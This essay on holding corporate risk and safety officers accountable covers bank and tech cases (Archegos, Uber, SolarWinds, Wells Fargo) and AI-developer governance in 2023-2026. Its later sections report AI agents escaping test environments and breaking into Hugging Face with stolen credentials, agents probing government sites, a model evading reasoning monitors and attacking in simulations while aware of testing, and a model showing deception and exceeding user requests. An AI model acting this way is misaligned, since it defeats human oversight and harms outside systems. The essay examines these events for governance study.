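Credit Suisse's risk posts were filled when the bank lost $5.5 billion in 2021 after one client, the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units whose staff were supposed to monitor and control this kind of risk.

Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate. The lawyers found no fraud and no shortage of controls. The bank's systems had identified the risks, which the lawyers called "conspicuous", and some employees had raised concerns appropriately, but neither the business nor the risk department heeded the signs. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Says Archegos Risks Not Properly Escalated* adds that the first and second lines of defence had failed to enforce limits or pass the problem upwards. The bank did not prioritise a plan to demand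 more collateral from Archegos as its positions became riskier. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank handed back $2.4 billion of collateral days before the default, equal to more than two-fifths of the eventual loss.

Seven units were watching the same client, and each could easily assume that another would deal with it, so a board needs one named person to be responsible for each major risk. Direct board access would have done little for Credit Suisse if the people in the risk department who were supposed to use it had not passed the warnings on.

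The lawyers worked for a committee of four directors from the boards of Credit Suisse and its subsidiaries. This is some reason for caution, because directors may prefer that lawyers blame managers rather than ask why the board noticed nothing. But the bank is unlikely to have invented the main facts, because they were embarrassing to it.

Credit Suisse punished 23 people, forced out nine executives and recouped about $70 million in pay. The recouped pay covered only 1.3% of the loss, so shareholders bore nearly all of it.

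### Three officers whom authorities pursued

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish was writing about people who operate automated machines, such as pilots, but a safety officer could end up in a similar position if they sign the release certificate while other executives set the launch date and the testing budget.

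But some officers deserve the blame they get. The best way to tell which ones do is to compare the accusation with what the officer controlled. Few officers control a company's strategy, but all of them control what they tell the board, the chief executive and regulators.

#### Joseph Sullivan

Joseph Sullivan was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber from 2015 to 2017, and also its deputy general counsel from August 2016. When he arrived, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security because of a breach in 2014. Sullivan gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security and testified about its encryption.

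In October 2016 hackers broke in again in much the same way and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan and colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement made the theft look like research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data.

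Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025). The appeal court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

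In a petition quoted in MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025), Sullivan argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over how a company handled a cybersecurity incident. The Star's *Uber’s troubled past haunts criminal case of former security chief* (2022) reports that before the trial he had tried to turn attention to Uber's past and present managers. He had a point, because the previous chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew that the hackers had signed what Sullivan called a "contract". Kalanick's knowledge is a reason to investigate other people too, but it doesn't make Sullivan's statements less false.

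On appeal, Sullivan also argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent when he personally had no duty to speak. McKeown and the other two judges didn't decide whether that would have been a crime. They held that if the jury found he had deliberately withheld information to influence the investigation, it must also have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty to disclose. Other officers can take some comfort that Sullivan was convicted for deliberate concealment rather than for failing to keep the hackers out.

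The case also illustrates the risk to boards of depending on one officer. Khosrowshahi had direct access to Uber's security chief, who was filtering the information.

#### Timothy Brown

The case against Timothy Brown was much weaker. Brown was the chief information security officer of SolarWinds, a software company at the centre of a major cyberattack that became public in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him and the company in October 2023. According to NYU's *Defendant Name*, a database of enforcement cases, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds had misled investors about "long-standing, pervasive, systemic" security weaknesses.

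In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims. A narrow fraud claim against Brown over certain statements about cybersecurity survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The two sides reached a provisional settlement in July 2025, but the SEC dropped the whole case that November and can't bring it again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. The agreement to end the case does not explain what had changed since July, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

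No court found Brown liable, and the last claim was never decided at trial. That claim concerned whether the company's statements about its security were true. A security chief can influence that, but has much less control over whether the company spends enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

#### Claudia Russ Anderson

Claudia Russ Anderson's case involves both kinds of accusation. From 2004 to 2016 she was group risk officer of the Community Bank, the division of the American bank Wells Fargo that ran its branches. Thousands of the division's employees, under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised.

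The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charged Russ Anderson in January 2020. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) banned her from banking and fined her $10 million, twice what the agency had sought. She appealed, and that October the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set the decision aside and replaced it. Russ Anderson paid no fine and admitted nothing, and the order states that it is not a ruling on the merits. She can work for a bank again if she shows its chief executive the order. The earlier decision's findings are therefore best read as accusations that she disputed.

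The most serious accusation was that Russ Anderson gave OCC examiners a false figure when they asked in 2015 how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. According to the OCC, she first mentioned 30 and later another 160, although she knew the true figure was at least 1,000 a year. She replied that the agency already had the information. That might show that she misled no one, but it would not justify giving a number she knew was far too low.

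The OCC also accused her of failing to challenge the sales goals and to warn her superiors about the misconduct. Her defence against this charge is stronger. She said that she had no power to lower the goals on her own, and that even the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, would have been ignored or replaced if she had proposed abolishing them. Russ Anderson reported to Tolstedt, so the job required her to challenge the person in charge of her career. She had no secondary reporting line to Wells Fargo's CRO, Michael Loughlin, until 2013.

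Two former chief administrative officers told the OCC that they had believed in 2013 that the problem was systemic, and Loughlin said he had realised this in early 2015. Russ Anderson's alleged silence therefore can't have been the only reason the bank did nothing. The acting comptroller answered that Russ Anderson had to object whether or not others knew. That seems right as a description of her job, because an objection forces a superior to respond and leaves a record. But not telling executives what they already knew is much less serious than keeping it from them.

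Outsiders also disagree about how fair the process was. The judge who ran the hearing drew harsh criticism, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Wells Fargo's former chief auditor and another senior auditor, whom the OCC had ordered to pay $8.5 million between them, settled for $150,000 in total. The agency told Banking Dive that all its actions were warranted and that it had held eleven former executives accountable. It also charged Tolstedt, the head of the business, so it did not pursue only the risk officer.

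| Officer | Power and access | Accusations about the officer's own conduct | What the officer controlled little | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Security chief and deputy general counsel, with access to two chief executives | Hid a breach, and misled the FTC and the new chief executive | Whether Uber's managers supported disclosure | Conviction upheld |
| Brown | Security chief | Misled investors about security | Whether the company could stop a sophisticated attack | SEC dropped the case |
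| Russ Anderson | Reported to the head of the division she checked, and later also to the CRO | Gave examiners false or incomplete answers, and did not object to the sales goals | The sales goals themselves | No fine or admission, and the original decision set aside |

### Whether personal liability helps

Supporters of personal liability argue that it gives an officer a reason to insist. If a safety officer says "I could go to prison if I sign this", a chief executive can't easily dismiss the objection as excessive caution. Sullivan's conviction makes the threat of prison credible when the document is a false statement to a regulator.

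The threat of a fine is weaker when it depends on an accident. Suppose an officer who stays silent about a dangerous release has a 2% chance of a $10 million fine, because the release would have to cause an accident and the authorities would have to trace it to the officer. The expected fine is $200,000. Suppose also that objecting carries a 30% chance of losing a job worth $1 million more than the next one, an expected loss of $300,000. An officer who cared only about money would stay silent. That would change if the chance of dismissal fell below 20% or the fine rose above $15 million, but few officers could pay such a fine.

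The most important factor is how differently officers are treated depending on whether they objected. If the authorities also fined objectors, but half as often, the expected cost of objecting in this example would rise from $300,000 to $400,000. Holding whoever was in the post liable for an accident can therefore make silence more attractive. Liability for lying doesn't have this problem, because an honest officer can avoid it entirely, and a lie can be discovered without an accident.

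Opponents worry that liability drives good candidates away. SolarWinds said that the end of the SEC's case should ease security chiefs' fear of a chilling effect, according to Particle.news' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case Over Sunburst Disclosures*. SolarWinds was a defendant, so this isn't independent evidence that the fear kept anyone from taking a job. But the fear is reasonable, given that Russ Anderson spent almost six years fighting charges and Brown spent two. Long cases that end in token settlements could easily deter capable candidates, even those who expect they would win, without deterring less scrupulous ones who notice how small the final penalties were.

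Candidates could also use the risk of liability to bargain for more power. Someone who may be held liable for a release has a strong argument for the right to see the raw test results first. Whether this works depends on how much the company wants that particular candidate, because a developer that needs an officer only to meet a formal requirement can hire someone less demanding.

Liability can also encourage officers to warn about everything so that nobody can later accuse them of silence. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, 800 of the officer's 1,700 warnings were correct, so a model with a warning had a 47% chance of being flawed. If the officer had instead warned the board about all 10,000, that chance would have been 10%, which the directors would have assumed anyway, so they would have learned nothing from the warnings.

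Some paperwork is useful, though. Russ Anderson said she had challenged the sales goals orally, but the acting comptroller gave this no weight because he found no record to support it. If she did object, a one-page memo might have spared her part of the case against her. It would also have required someone to answer the objection.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Independent control over exceptions has the best support of the safeguards these cases suggest. With it, Lehman's managers would have needed the agreement of someone with no stake in the deals before they broke the limit. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has long required this kind of approval, but it has so many other protections that nobody can tell how much this one contributes. An AI developer's board could require the safety officer's written consent to any change in a danger threshold, and receive a list of every change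 the officer refused.

The evidence that attentive board committees help comes mainly from the bank studies, which link active committees to smaller losses. Such a committee might have asked why Credit Suisse was returning collateral to Archegos, or why SVB still had no risk officer in September. It could have asked either question without special powers, given enough time and interest.

Less evidence supports protecting officers from dismissal, and it comes mainly from the experiment in which long-term contracts made auditors more likely to report fraud. These cases include no comparable test of a board hearing, written reasons for dismissal or a ban on gagging departing officers. The HBOS case gives some reason for doubt, since the regulator knew about Moore's dismissal years before the bank failed. Still, these protections take little effort, and a private meeting between the directors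 and each departing safety officer would take only an hour.

A contract can also promise to pay an officer's legal costs, except when the officer has deliberately deceived the board or a regulator. Without that exception, the company would be insuring conduct like Sullivan's. A settlement can also limit what the company pays. Russ Anderson's bars her from passing its costs on to Wells Fargo except where banking rules allow it. An officer who can't count on the company to pay has more reason to put objections in writing while the board can still act on them.

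## What has happened at AI developers

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This is the clearest public case of safety staff changing a decision at an AI developer. But public accounts credit researchers and managers, and none shows that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) made the decision or that anyone took the matter to a board. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive must both approve every Risk Report. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

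### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such tests, but Microsoft ran this one without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

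OpenAI's directors learned of the skipped approval by chance. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, they had just finished a six-hour meeting in which neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, mentioned it. An employee then stopped one of the directors in a corridor and asked about it. A safety officer who regularly briefed the board could have told all the directors at once.

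Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

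Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, helped lead a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors about the conduct of Sam Altman, the chief executive, and had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the problems it described disappear. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Altman was back four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

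Sutskever had better access than any safety officer is likely to get, because he had a vote on the board. He warned the directors in his own words and they acted on it, but they could not sustain their decision. They had explained very little to the staff, so the staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that few of them knew. An officer's access to the board is less useful if the board would lose a public fight with the chief executive.

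However, an outside review found that the chief executive's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety. The former directors' account is compatible with much of that finding. A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety approvals has lost trust in him and also has a safety problem, even if it doesn't object to any particular model.

### Resignations and turnover

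Jan Leike, who led the safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the previous summer. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get enough for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

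Leike had a senior post, a public promise of resources and a co-leader who had sat on the board until the crisis, but managers still controlled the computing power. NASA's safety staff had the same problem when the Shuttle programme paid for their work. Less than two weeks after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board set up the SSC. Altman was one of its first members and left that September. OpenAI did not present the committee as a response to the resignations, so the timing is only weak evidence that the resignations caused it.

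OpenAI has repeatedly lost safety leaders. In December 2025 it was advertising for a head of preparedness, who runs its work on catastrophic risks, although it had created the post only two years earlier. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that one of the company's top safety and policy executives was due to leave on July 24, 2026. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as the latest in a string of safety leaders to go.

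A departure is poor evidence of a dispute, because people also leave for better jobs, and several OpenAI staff have gone to Anthropic. But turnover is a problem whatever the reason. Unlike the long-serving head of the US Navy's reactor programme, a safety officer who leaves after 18 months has little time to learn where people hide bad news.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information that would help with a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the break-in as the start of the turmoil over safety at leading AI companies. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times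 in three weeks, although OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

No public account describes anyone at OpenAI warning beforehand that this could happen, though somebody should have noticed the gap in its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools.

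A safety officer who checked only whether OpenAI was following its own policy might have missed this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against the risks of development itself once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. At the "High" level, below that, the main requirement is that the company reduce the risks before it releases the model. But the break-in came from a test inside the company. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High for hacking, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated (Fortune, 2026).

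An officer could usefully have asked which tests nobody was watching, though the question might not have been popular. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Before the break-in, an officer who asked for that much to guard against something that had never happened would have needed strong support from the board.

### The slowdown of Astra

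OpenAI stopped some research after the break-in and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, had shown such strong hacking skills in tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the steps it took, which included isolating the test environments, monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and pausing internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new security rules.

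The large training run restarted on August 28. By September 1 OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

This slowdown seems to have happened without anyone having to win an argument for it. A test result crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set in 2023, and the framework specified what should follow. That is good evidence for setting thresholds in advance, and it fits NASA's and the Navy's experience of putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It is weaker evidence for having a safety officer, because the public accounts do not describe any officer's part in the slowdown. The break-in a few weeks earlier had also made caution much easier to defend.

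The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how little outsiders can learn about internal disagreement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about this trend. Tomek Korbak had investigated why this group of models had become harder to monitor, and he and two colleagues later wrote that developers should not take steps that make monitoring even harder. It is not public whether any of them objected to the release.

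OpenAI's honeypot tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, recorded no such attempts by GPT-6 Astra, compared with attempts in 56% of tests by GPT-5.6 Sol. But on September 28 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour might differ in real use. A board that saw only OpenAI's results would have had a more favourable view of the model than one that also saw the institute's.

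### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after agents entered government websites without authorisation. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it.

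OpenAI delayed its latest model because of concerns its researchers had voiced, according to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

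OpenAI sacrificed enough by scrapping Astra 6.1 for the decision to be taken seriously. It gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI plans to build later models on the same base, so it gave up one version of the product but kept the underlying technology.

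On the scale set out at the start, this case reaches the second level, because the researchers' concerns changed a decision. Whether the change reduced harm is unknown. As far as outsiders can tell, it happened without any of the formal steps that proposals for safety officers focus on. Managers may have listened because they agreed, because two months of bad news had made another incident too damaging, or because they expected the SSC to intervene if they didn't.

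### Whether the SSC made the decisions

No available source shows that the SSC, rather than management, decided on the August slowdown or the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 3 do not mention the committee, and Jain, a manager, explained the September decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders make such decisions with oversight from the SSC. Most likely, managers made both decisions, and the committee either reviewed them or had no reason to interfere.

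The committee could still have had influence in private. It can request a delay without announcing it, and managers may prefer to present the delay as the company's own idea. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether the four-person panel had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power.

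The SSC gained a more outspoken member between the two decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He was encouraged that the other members took the risk seriously, but wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the public can give the SSC little credit or blame for either decision. OpenAI could change this with little effort by stating, with each release or delay, when the committee received the test results and whether it asked for changes.

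### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, days after the GPT-6.1 decision, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. One of them, Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes.

OpenAI and the dismissed employees disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish details. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given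 her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the advisory group and another oversight body a week after losing their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the norms of the time. Balesni had been discussing his work on industry-wide limits with board members and senior executives, and believed they supported it. If his account is right, contact with directors did not protect him. In the letter, the three ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

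Outsiders can't tell who is right, any more than they could when HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety staff handle some of the most dangerous ones. But the three knew a recent failure unusually well, and their former colleagues don't know exactly what they did wrong. Korbak and colleagues say this has made other employees afraid to speak. Vague reasons would have that effect even if OpenAI was right on every point. The SSC could have limited the damage by hearing all three before they left and stating publicly whether it accepted the company's reasons. Neither side's account describes such a hearing.

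### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. Jared Kaplan, who is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

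The RSO proposes policy changes with the chief executive, so the officer who would have had to enforce the pause helped to propose dropping it. The officer then defended the change in public. An officer who believes that a rule would do harm ought to tell the board, and Anthropic changed the rule openly, whereas Lehman's managers left their limit formally in place and ignored it. But a chief science officer would have wanted the pause dropped anyway, because it would have stopped the officer's own research, and the board had no separate safety officer to give it a second opinion.

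Critics made two objections. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, warned that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Others said Anthropic had broken a promise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that cited the dropped commitment and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

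The old promise may have had less force than its defenders suggest. Anthropic never publicly used it to stop training, so nobody knows whether it would have done so if stopping cost billions of dollars. But a written rule gives an officer something to cite, as OpenAI's threshold did with Astra. After the rewrite, an RSO who wants a delay may first have to make a case about what competitors are doing, which is much harder to prove.

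Some dissent at Anthropic has gone straight to the public. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on the early stages of training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 with a letter on X. It drew more than 100 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter brought three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. A channel that only safety staff can use would miss warnings from people like Coxon, because his job was to build models rather than check them.

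### How well Anthropic's internal checks worked

Anthropic has sometimes published its own lapses. In October 2024, when Kaplan became RSO, it disclosed that it had completed one set of tests a few days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a task several times. The hacking tests described earlier also lacked such techniques. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk. The disclosure is to its credit, but it also shows that a developer with a named safety officer can still omit these techniques.

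METR's work in late 2026 was a harder test because outsiders did the checking. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered METR's questions about the methods of a Risk Report. The next month, METR published an estimate based on access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR also reviewed the August Risk Report and concluded that it had understated this acceleration.

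The mistake concerns how much AI speeds up research, one of the most important quantities in Anthropic's policy. The policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, and it applies whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. If METR is right, the employees and executives who checked the August report missed the understatement, and all of them worked at the company whose research was accelerating.

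One explanation is that the officers did not want to find that they had crossed the threshold. Another is that the pace changed so quickly that an estimate that was sensible in the summer looked too low by the autumn. Kaplan's two jobs make it hard to rule out the first explanation. As head of research, he probably knew more about the speed-up than anyone else who had to approve the report, but he also had more to lose from a high estimate. A safety officer who did not also run research would have been easier to trust but might have known less about the speed-up.

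On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may already have been about to make it. Either way, the outside evaluators corrected the record about three months after the report, and the board had received the milder version first. Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up too.

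### Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, took a warning to the company's board. In late 2023 he found that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexual pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When he posted an open letter online, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's directors and to the Federal Trade Commission. CNBC reported that within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. CNBC had also just published a story about the images, so the change may have been due more to bad publicity than to the directors.

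Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The people responsible for checking the rules had approved them, including legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. As far as the public knows, nobody had raised a concern that could have been kept from the board, and better access to the board can't help if the safety officer sees nothing wrong.

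Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made to governments, and the company denied doing so. No account has emerged of anyone inside the company objecting.

xAI is the hardest case for any officer. CNN reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk, who controls the company, had been unhappy about limits on its Grok chatbot, and that three members of its small safety team had recently left. Grok was then producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. An officer at such a company could have every right to address the board and still be addressing the same person.

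### What the public record leaves out

The episodes differ in how the public came to know about them, and this affects what they seem to show.

| Episode | Who objected, and how | Did it reach the board? | What happened to the decision | Main public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An employee, in a corridor | Yes, by chance | No known change | Former staff and journalists |
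| Removal of Altman, 2023 | Sutskever, by memo | Yes | The board fired Altman, who returned in four days | Court testimony and former directors |
| OpenAI safety team's resources, 2024 | Leike, to leaders and then on X | Unknown | OpenAI dissolved the team | Leike's posts |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known | Not applicable | OpenAI expanded monitoring afterwards | OpenAI and METR |
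| Astra slowdown, 2026 | A test result triggered a written rule | Unknown | OpenAI delayed the model | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety researchers, by an undisclosed channel | Unknown | OpenAI withheld the model | Press report, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Mainly outside critics | The board approves such changes | Anthropic dropped the promise | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, 2026 | METR, in a published review | Unknown | Anthropic later declared the threshold met | METR |
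| Copilot Designer, 2024 | Jones, by letter | He wrote to the directors | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Jones and the press |

In both cases where a company held back a model before any known harm from it, the company itself confirmed and explained the decision. Most accounts of ignored or missing warnings come from people who had left the company, journalists and courts. Companies have good reason to publicise their restraint. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the news of the August slowdown to one outlet first. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that both companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Companies can be slower to disclose bad news. When OpenAI's agents got into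 Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials, according to Jackson.

Former employees' accounts are skewed in the other direction, because people who are content with how a dispute ended rarely write open letters about it. Until May 2024, some unhappy former employees could not write freely because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

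Disputes that end quietly are probably the largest gap in the evidence. Suppose the safety officers at two developers each have 50 disagreements with managers in a year, and one officer wins 30 while the other wins five. If, at each developer, the company announces three wins and four losses leak, the public sees the same record for both officers, although one wins 60% of the time and the other 10%.

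A developer could close part of that gap without revealing any secrets by publishing how many objections its safety officer raised in a year, how many reached the board, and how many changed a decision. A company could inflate these numbers by counting trivial wins, so an outside reviewer would need to check a sample. Anthropic could include the numbers in its planned annual series of public benefit reports. The first, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.
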